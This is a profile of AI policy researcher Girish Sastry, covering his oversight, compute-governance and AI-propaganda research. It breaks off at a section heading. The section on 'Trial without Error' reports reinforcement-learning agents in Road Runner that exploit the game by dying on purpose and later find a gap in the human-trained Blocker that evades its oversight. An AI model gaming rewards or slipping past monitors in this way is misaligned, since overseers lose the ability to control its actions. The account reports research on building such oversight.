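# Girish Sastry: career and published work in AI policy

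## Education, early research and years at OpenAI

Girish Sastry is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2024 and has worked independently since. Sastry is probably best known in the field for *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written with Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and others. It addresses the need of governments that want to regulate AI for something they can see and count. Chips are easier to count than ideas or data. Sastry also co-wrote the papers that introduced two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and CLIP, and a 2023 report on AI-written propaganda.

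In this work, compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from accidents or unintended behaviour. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

### Career timeline

- 2017: Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, proposed a way for humans to keep an AI system from doing harm while it learns. Sastry's printed affiliation is the University of Oxford.
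- 2018: Saunders and colleagues published a short conference version, with Sastry still at Oxford.
- 2019: Sastry joined OpenAI and worked on a historical study of compute.
- 2020 to 2023: Sastry co-wrote the GPT-3 and CLIP papers, the propaganda report, and a long report on how AI developers can back up their claims.
- 2024: The paper on computing power appeared in February. Sastry left OpenAI the same year.
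- 2025: In April, as Fortune reported, Sastry joined other former employees in a court brief and an open letter about OpenAI's corporate structure.
- Since leaving: Sastry has been an independent researcher and a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

No first-hand public source documents Sastry's education, and the Oxford affiliation does not show whether Sastry was there as a student, an employee or a visitor.

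### *Trial without Error* (2017)

Sastry's earliest known paper is on technical AI safety rather than policy, the subject of Sastry's later work. William Saunders was first author and Sastry second, and the others were Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*. The institute supported the project, as did a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Evans gave a talk with the same title as the paper in Toronto in 2016, so the work was under way by then, but it is not clear when Sastry joined. Evans's slides for a later talk, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, name Sastry as one of five collaborators.

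The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the common "model-free" form, the agent does not build a model of its surroundings to predict the consequences of its actions, so it has to take a bad action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. amacfie (2020), in *Q&A with William Saunders*, used the example of a car that learns from practice trips and loses points for running someone over, which would be unacceptable even once on a real road.

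Saunders and colleagues therefore set an unusually strict goal of no catastrophes at any point in training. They counted an action as catastrophic if the human overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and did not try to define the term formally. For example, a learner may drive too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. They called their scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning.

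1. At each step the agent observes the state of the game, *s*, and proposes an action, *a*. A human sees both before the action takes effect.
2. If the action looks catastrophic, the human sends a safe action, *a\**, to the game in its place, and the agent receives a penalty, *r\**, instead of the normal reward. Otherwise the action goes through.
3. The software stores every pair (*s*, *a*), with a label for whether the human blocked it.
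4. The researchers pause the game and train a second program, the "Blocker", to reproduce the human's decisions from those labels.
5. The Blocker takes over from the human, the game returns to full speed, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays on permanently.

In step 4, missing a single catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action, because the aim is to prevent every catastrophe and a needless block only slows the agent's learning a little. The Blocker gives each action a score, and the researchers blocked everything above a cut-off. They suggested starting with a very low cut-off, which blocks far too much, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

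They tested the scheme on three Atari video games. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The right move can avert all three at the last moment. The overseer's job was therefore easy and took no skill at the game, but the test was also easier than much of real life, where the fatal mistake may come long before the accident.

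Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves. This is one of the few tasks that Sastry's published papers attribute to Sastry by name. The human phase lasted 4.5 hours according to the paper's account of the experiments, but four hours according to its abstract and its cost calculation for Pong.

With no oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. HIRL prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Without retraining, the Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not learned from, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

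A comparison in Pong shows why the blocking has to continue. The researchers gave another agent large penalties for catastrophes but did not stop it from causing them. Its catastrophe rate fell, then levelled off above zero. The likely cause is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. To check, they counted how often a fully trained agent still attempted a blocked action, and found 0.012 attempts per game with learning switched on and 0.003 with it off. Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not lower the rate while learning continued (it was 0.079), but the attempts stopped when learning was also switched off.

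The results in Road Runner were worse. Agents in that game are known to learn to die at exactly the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this. After about 16 million frames, however, the agent found another version, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

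That is a fiftyfold improvement on having no overseer, but it still fails the paper's own standard of zero. One weakness is that an agent that gains reward by getting past the Blocker will end up searching for its gaps through random exploration alone. Another is that the human labels contained enough mistakes that 20 minutes of cleanup cut the deaths by a factor of twenty.

The larger obstacle was labour. The paper gives a simple formula for the time a human must spend watching:

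*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time the human spends on each observation, *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophe. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, for a total of just under four and a half hours. But *ρ* was that low only because an untrained agent causes catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, *ρ* rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the human would have had to watch for an estimated year or more.

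Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complex settings. They suggested several ways to reduce the human supervision needed, such as agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the human is still supervising, and programs that call for the human only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation. These suggestions don't help with tasks that move too fast for a person to intervene.

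Robotics researchers have since started using human corrections as training material. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems that use novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in. In its own system, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, and a human takes over only as a backstop.

### OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

Sastry was at OpenAI from 2019 to 2024, according to Sastry's signature on the April 2025 open letter *Not for Private Gain*.

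Sastry's first known work from those years is about measuring compute. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had estimated how much computation went into training well-known AI systems, in an analysis the company published as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They argued that progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that only compute is easy to quantify. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the arithmetic operations in one pass through the model and multiplied by the number of passes in training. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. The two methods gave nearly the same answer for AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

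An addendum extended the analysis back to 1959. Sevilla (2022) cites it as "Sastry et al. (2019)", which makes Sastry the first author, and counts ten added papers from before 2012. In that older period compute doubled about every two years, roughly in step with the general improvement of computer chips, and the field's well-known booms and slumps barely showed in the figures. The historical estimates are much rougher than the original ones: they were meant to be accurate only to the nearest power of ten, rather than within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size do not threaten the main finding, because the difference between doubling times of two years and 3.4 months is so large. The addendum closed by advising policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming so expensive. This small piece of work combines a technical measurement with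 a policy recommendation, as does much of Sastry's later writing.

At OpenAI, Sastry was on the Policy Research team. Chahal, a researcher in the team's geopolitics group, described its job as understanding OpenAI's present and possible effects on the world and recommending policies for advanced AI to the company and to people outside it. Miles Brundage, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, led the team. According to his website, he joined OpenAI's Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist, later became Head of Policy Research, and was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness when he left in 2024. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

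In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits the Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. He says the teams also drove the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, and published on language models, AI regulation and compute. Brundage is describing teams he managed, and he does not say who did what.

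The best source on Sastry's part in this work is MATS's short mentor biography, *Girish Sastry*. It says Sastry worked on AI forecasting (estimating how AI will develop), compute governance (using control over computing power, or information about it, to reach policy goals) and security policy. It also mentions an interest in "technical approaches to achieving policy goals", which fits both the 2019 addendum and the 2024 paper.

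Neither the signature list nor the MATS biography gives a month or a reason for Sastry's departure from OpenAI. Brundage also left in 2024, and OpenAI then divided the AGI Readiness team among other groups, but no available source connects Sastry's departure with either event.

### What a name on a long author list means

Nearly everything Sastry has published has several authors, and some of it has dozens. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists 59 on its first page, roughly in order of contribution, with Sastry 44th. The report examines how AI developers could prove their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy to people who have no reason to take their word, and it makes ten recommendations. According to a note on the first page, contributors wrote, researched or reviewed one or more sections, and some also contributed through a workshop or later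 discussions. Except for the lead authors, inclusion "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report," according to the same note.

Two of the ten recommendations are about compute. One is that a laboratory should measure in detail how much a single project uses, and the other is that governments should pay for more of it in universities. The second is close to the advice at the end of the 2019 addendum. The author list shows only that Sastry took part and was willing to be named, so the similarity is not enough to attribute the recommendation to him.

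Sastry, by contrast, is the first-named author of the 2024 paper on computing power and one of its three corresponding authors. The names are again listed roughly by contribution. But the disclaimer on the first page is broader than the one from 2020, since authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, with no exception for the lead authors. Nor should the paper be read as the position of any author's employer, which in Sastry's case was OpenAI.

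## Model papers and the study of misuse, 2020 to 2023

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, ends with a list of who did what, so Sastry's part in it is unusually clear. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word and can then write text of its own. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The paper's main finding was that a model of this size could take on a new task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

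According to the contributions statement, Sastry and seven colleagues "implemented the downstream tasks and the software framework for supporting them", including the creation of synthetic tasks. Sastry and Amanda Askell "conducted the human evaluations of the model", and Sastry was one of the ten people who wrote the paper. The statement credits the analysis of malicious use to Ariel Herbert-Voss, not Sastry.

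### Telling GPT-3's news from the real thing

The human evaluations tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had language models of eight sizes write an article for each. They first gave each model three real articles as examples, then had it write five versions of each article. Software picked the version closest in length to the human article, so that nobody could choose the most convincing one.

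About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. Everyone saw all 25 headlines, about half with the human-written article and half with the machine-written one. A second version of the quiz swapped them. Participants rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses. The researchers recruited 718 people in all and excluded 97 who failed a check question.

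They also checked that participants were paying attention by using deliberately bad articles from a control model, a small model that saw no example articles and had extra randomness in its output. Careful readers should have caught these articles.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 160 million | 86% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% |
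| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%, so people could barely tell the largest model's articles from real ones. They did worse on the larger models' articles even though they spent more time on them. Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, but people did better against the 760-million-parameter model than against the next smaller one. That test also excluded 24 of its 81 participants because of their answers to the check question, more than any other test did.

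These articles were only about 200 words, and earlier research had found that people get better at spotting machine text in longer passages. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters stories. Readers' accuracy was 88% for the control model's articles and again 52% for GPT-3's.

The quiz was artificial in ways that made fakes both harder and easier to spot. Participants could not look anything up, although factual errors are one of the better clues, since GPT-3 had only the headline and had to invent the rest. But they knew that some of the articles were fake, which ordinary readers have no particular reason to suspect. The test also measured only whether the text passed as human, and readers can think a person wrote an article without believing what it says.

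The result still matters for misuse because spam, phishing, fake essays and propaganda all need people who can write well enough, which limits how much gets produced. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 could cost only a few cents in energy. Even so, they did not think the threat was immediate. On the fraud and misinformation forums they monitored, they saw plenty of talk about misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups either. Reliability was one obstacle, because if a propaganda bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, a person still has to read everything it produces.

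### CLIP, Codex, embeddings and GPT-4

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, connects images with language. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One part of the system turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training adjusts both parts so that the lists are close together for a matching pair and far apart for a mismatched one. A user can then sort photographs by typing in the possible labels, and CLIP picks the closest label for each photograph.

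CLIP makes it easy to build an image classifier for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. The paper's broader-impacts section tested two of the risks, bias and surveillance. To test for bias, the researchers had CLIP label photographs of faces, with crime-related and animal labels among the choices. The rate of wrong labels varied by race, gender and age. To test its use in surveillance, they had CLIP classify security-camera images and name celebrities from photographs. Sastry is one of the paper's authors, but it is not clear whether Sastry worked on these tests.

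Sastry's role is harder to determine in three other OpenAI papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Sastry is sixteenth of its 58 authors, and William Saunders, the first author of *Trial without Error*, is another. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) applied a matching method much like CLIP's to text and code, mainly to improve search. The resulting model beat the previous best method of its type by 23.4% on one standard search test. Sastry is an author of that paper and of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but the author credits alone don't show what he did on either. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training compute. Sastry's 2019 work on the history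 of compute had depended on developers publishing that kind of detail.

### The report on influence operations

The GPT-3 paper covers misuse in a few pages. Sastry returned to the subject at much greater length as second-named author of *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), with Josh Goldstein, Micah Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova. The report examines how language models might change propaganda campaigns and what people could do about it. Sastry and Gentzel worked on it for OpenAI, and the others came from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

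The three institutions worked together for a year. In October 2021 they held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning, sent them a paper to discuss, and then spent months on more research. The report is not presented as the participants' consensus. Its authors acknowledged that they might be biased, since several of them worked for AI developers.

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023), which Sastry co-wrote, defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. An operation can spread true messages and still meet this definition if it conceals who is behind them. Employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists.

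#### Actors, behaviours and content

The paper organises the possible changes using a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates who runs a campaign, how they run it and what they publish.

They expected cheaper text to bring in more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. By then, individuals had already shown how little effort it took to spread machine-written text. One researcher had adapted a public model to imitate posts on the message board 4chan and published more than 30,000 of its posts there. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

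Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change the behaviour of influence operations by increasing their scale and enabling new tactics. The models could write a different article for each type of reader, which would take too many human writers, or argue with people one at a time as chatbots. In one experiment they described, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied slightly less often to the GPT-3 emails on some topics, with no measurable difference on others.

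The authors expected language models to produce content that is better written and harder to detect. Platforms often find fake accounts because the accounts post identical text, and a language model can reword the same message repeatedly. Copying has also exposed longer articles. The Inside Syria Media Center, a Russian military intelligence front, was discovered after its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another.

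The economic argument is simple enough to write down. Suppose a propagandist pays workers an hourly wage *w*. A worker can write *L*<sub>h</sub> posts an hour, or review *L*<sub>r</sub> posts that a model has written. A share *p* of the model's posts are usable, and each costs *c* to generate. Then *n* usable posts cost:

- *n* × *w* / *L*<sub>h</sub> if people write them
- (*n* / *p*) × (*c* + *w* / *L*<sub>r</sub>) if a model writes them and people check them

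With a public model, or one that serves many campaigns, *c* is close to zero. The machine is then cheaper whenever

*L*<sub>r</sub> / *L*<sub>h</sub> > 1 / *p*

If one post in five is usable, for example, the model saves labor as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy when posts are short. But the formula covers only the cost of writing. A campaign also needs convincing accounts and a way to get its posts in front of people.

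#### Where to intervene

To use a language model, a propagandist needs an existing model, access to it, a way to spread the text, and readers the text can sway. Goldstein and colleagues looked for countermeasures at each of these points and judged them by technical feasibility, social feasibility, possible harm and likely effect.

| Stage | Examples of countermeasures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
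| Building the model | Make output easier to detect; limit data collection; control access to AI chips | Needs wide agreement, and the technology for detecting text is uncertain |
| Getting access | Restrict who may use a model and how; guard against theft | Propagandists can switch to a less restricted model |
| Spreading the text | Have platforms and AI companies share information; require proof that a user is a person | Determined operators can often pass the checks |
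| Forming a belief | Teach media literacy; offer readers AI tools for judging sources | May make people distrust accurate sources as well |

Some of the measures, such as training models to be more truthful, could backfire. Effective propaganda often starts from something true and then exaggerates it or leaves out context, so a skilled propagandist may produce more persuasive material with a truthful model than with one that makes things up.

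Usage restrictions are easy to carry out but achieve little. Companies that offer a model over the internet, without giving out copies, can ask customers to state their purpose and cut them off if they use the model for something else. They can also limit access to trusted institutions, cap the amount of text per user, or block certain requests. None of this needs new technology. OpenAI originally required GPT-3 users to submit their purposes.

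Restricting access to a model burdens the company that does it, because manual review is slow and customers may go elsewhere. It hinders legitimate users as well as propagandists. OpenAI replaced its early review process with a faster, more automated sign-up. Tight restrictions also leave more power with the few companies that own the best models. They work only if most providers adopt them, and each has a commercial reason not to. A marketing firm that sells propaganda on the side could probably pass the checks, and a cap on output does little against a campaign that needs only a few well-aimed articles.

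Another problem is that restrictions on some models matter much less once anyone can download a model that is good enough for the same misuse. The authors thought restrictions could still make misuse somewhat harder for as long as the restricted models were clearly better.

#### How the forecast has held up

Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, and they did not expect any reasonable set of countermeasures to prevent this use completely. The first judgment was safe, because a model can help a propagandist just by saving time. They were more cautious about whether the propaganda would change anyone's mind.

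Sastry and his co-authors had mixed evidence on whether AI-written propaganda would influence people. In one experiment, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. But a study of Twitter users who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts in late 2017 found "no substantial effects" on their political attitudes or engagement. If a real campaign had so little effect, matching its quality would not achieve much. They also pointed out that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence, and that propaganda can damage trust in honest sources even when it persuades nobody.

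One of the report's open questions was when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. OpenAI answered it by launching ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before the report came out. OpenAI's threat reports from 2024 and 2025 describe covert propaganda campaigns that used its models to write and translate posts, but most of these campaigns drew little engagement from real people. This is more consistent with a forecast that propagandists would adopt such tools than with a forecast of mass persuasion. The evidence is incomplete, though, because OpenAI can report only the accounts it catches, and a campaign that runs on a downloaded model doesn't use the company's systems.

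### Release without giving away the weights

One of the few pieces Sastry wrote alone was also about access to models. It was an extended commentary on a Stanford report about foundation models, Stanford's term for models, such as GPT-3, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, published in October 2021, Bommasani and Liang (2021) thanked Sastry and six others for their commentaries on the report.

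Sastry argued that developers have more choices than releasing a model or keeping it private, and that "there may be a vast and underexplored design space of release options". In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues quoted that line and tried to map the options by asking what to release, to whom, when and how. Their options included publishing only a paper, running tests on behalf of outsiders, offering access over the internet, and handing over the weights (the trained parameters). A developer could also start with trusted colleagues and widen access after safety tests. Liang and colleagues also proposed a review board to advise on researchers' requests, although the developer would keep the final decision.

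In a short, undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted under the username Girish_Sastry, Sastry also expressed interest in funding work that could show "how much we can learn about models without distributing weights". The case for restricting access to a model is much stronger if outsiders can still study it properly.

Supporters of open release point out that researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and try new ways of retraining it, and that no company can withdraw their access if it dislikes the results. Liang and colleagues argued that no single organisation can foresee every risk, so people from many institutions and backgrounds need to be able to examine the models. They also suggested a compromise in which researchers work with the weights on computers that the developer controls. This would allow deeper study, but the developer would still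 decide who gets access.

The other argument for openness is about the size of the danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* uses the idea of marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools. The evidence of added risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. This is a fair challenge to the propaganda report, since influence operations ran for years without language models. But anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them, so a mistake in favour of caution is easier to correct.

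CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes an April 2026 TIME article on how leading developers are restricting access to their strongest models, such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos. The worry is cyberattacks and dangerous biology rather than propaganda.

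## The 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sastry and colleagues in February 2024, argues that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who develops what, and enforce rules. In their work on propaganda, Goldstein, Sastry and their co-authors found that restricting who may use a model is much less effective once people can download one that is good enough. The 2024 paper looks at an earlier point of control: the thousands of chips used for training, which, unlike a trained model, cannot be copied.

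Eight of the nineteen authors are primary authors, meaning they contributed most to the paper's direction and content. Sastry's two fellow corresponding authors are Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. The authors disagreed widely about which, if any, of the policies they describe would be desirable, so a policy's inclusion in the paper does not mean that Sastry recommends it.

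### How fast compute has grown

The 2024 paper builds partly on the 2019 addendum to OpenAI's study of compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) credit the addendum to Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. OpenAI explained that the researchers rebuilt the older models in software where possible to count their operations.

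Sevilla and colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems. They estimated a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010, close to the addendum's two years. For the period since then, they found a doubling time of about six months, much longer than the 3.4 months OpenAI had estimated from 15 systems. They attributed the difference to OpenAI's small sample and its assumption of a single trend. Their own data showed a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They thanked both Sastry and Belfield, so the 2024 paper's three corresponding authors already had some connection through this work.

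By the 2024 paper's count, the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. That gives the doubling time directly:

- number of doublings = log₂(350,000,000) ≈ 28.4
- doubling time = 156 months / 28.4 ≈ 5.5 months

Cheaper chips account for only a little of this growth. The computation a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, or grew 37- to 90-fold over the same period. Most of the rest came from developers spending more money on more chips. Other estimates of the pace are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives 4.2-fold a year for the largest models after 2018. Both correspond to a doubling time of just under six months.

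Developers pay for computing power because the results are fairly predictable. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its compute, data and size increase, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Particular skills are less predictable and can improve suddenly. Still, a government that knows who owns the largest clusters of chips has a rough idea of who could build the most capable general-purpose models.

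### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues compared the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
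| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large clusters are detectable because they need so much electricity and cooling. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not what its chips are doing, and most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose hardware.

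Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. A published algorithm has neither property. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also easy to quantify, since chips have known speeds and memory sizes and an inspector can count them.

The AI chip supply chain has several bottlenecks. When the paper appeared, only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A rule that binds a few companies can therefore affect nearly every large AI developer.

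In an appendix, Sastry and his co-authors compare chips with uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that governments track. They acknowledge that the comparison fails in two important ways. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. A person who obtains a model's weights can also skip the expensive training, whereas a weapon design is of little use without the uranium.

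Sastry and colleagues thought that regulating only harmful uses of finished models, as regulators do with most products, would be inadequate for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. Even one small deployment could do great damage, for example by helping to design a pathogen. Some of these dangers could arise while a company is still using the model only internally.

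### Three uses of compute and how ready they were

Compulsory reporting was the most developed policy for visibility. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at a third of its maximum speed, the rate OpenAI had usually assumed in its 2018 estimates, a cluster at that threshold would take about 35 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold for training runs.

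Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are a natural second source of information. They already record chip-hours for billing, and could check the identity of their largest customers much as banks do. This policy was partly in force when the paper came out, although no publicly known model had yet crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Sastry and his co-authors warned that a regulator's collection of these reports would be a very attractive target for spies. They also suggested pairing the reports with outside audits of developers.

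Allocation means steering compute towards some users or projects. The most obvious example was subsidised computing for universities and other public-interest researchers, which the United States and Britain were already setting up through national AI research resources. Governments can quickly hand out credits for commercial cloud services, but this strengthens the largest cloud companies. Building public machines avoids that problem but requires new institutions. Either way, the recipients need staff who can use the chips well.

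The paper also describes a much more ambitious form of allocation, a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a rate that kept AI progress in step with safety work. Such a reserve would raise chip prices, and its stock would lose value as better chips appeared. It would also give its managers enormous power, and the paper leaves open whether anyone should have it.

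Enforcement was the least ready of the three. In one proposal, each AI chip would carry a small security processor holding a digital licence:

1. The regulator sets the permitted uses and issues a cryptographically signed licence.
2. The chip checks the licence before it runs at full speed.
3. The regulator renews the licence periodically if the owner follows the rules.
4. If the licence expires or is invalid, the chip slows down or stops.

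A licensing system that can switch off computers would let a government restrict certain uses instead of denying chips to a whole country. But Sastry and colleagues called such methods "highly speculative" and said their feasibility and security were unproven. An attacker who gained control of the system could shut down computers that other people depend on.

### Risks and guardrails

The paper has a long section on the harm that governing compute could do. People use computing for almost everything, so monitoring it can expose private information and trade secrets. Identity checks and licences cost money, and a threshold that affects only a few companies today could cover much of the industry as compute use grows. The paper cites critics such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who worry that control over compute would concentrate power. Large companies might also capture the regulator and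 use its rules to keep out competitors.

Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails:

1. Leave out consumer devices, small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI.
2. Use privacy-preserving methods, such as a system that tells the regulator only whether a computation complied.
3. Save controls on compute for harms too large to put right afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.
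4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write legal limits into the system, including judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

The first guardrail is less restrictive than it may sound, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The paper estimates that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which is probably far too low. The calculation uses GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the same prices and chip speeds give about $520 million for 10²⁶. The higher figure supports the paper's argument that a high threshold spares individuals, universities and small companies.

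Improvements in consumer chips complicate controls on computing power. If developers learn to train advanced models on large numbers of gaming chips, a government will have to widen its controls or rely on other tools, which the paper favors.

### Thresholds and export controls since the paper

The federal reporting rule ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. California then adopted the same computing threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

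The European Union set its threshold ten times lower than California's. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

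Export controls predate these laws and use compute for a different purpose. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most relevant AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them, and it updated the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues did not endorse the controls. They noted reports of smuggling and that a restricted buyer could still rent chips through the cloud. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would weaken American influence over compute in the long run. Defenders reply that China was working towards independence well before 2022.

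American policy on chip exports has since changed direction more than once. The Biden administration issued a much wider licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The supply chain gives the US government a great deal of leverage, which it can use for trade bargaining as easily as for safety.

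### The efficiency objection

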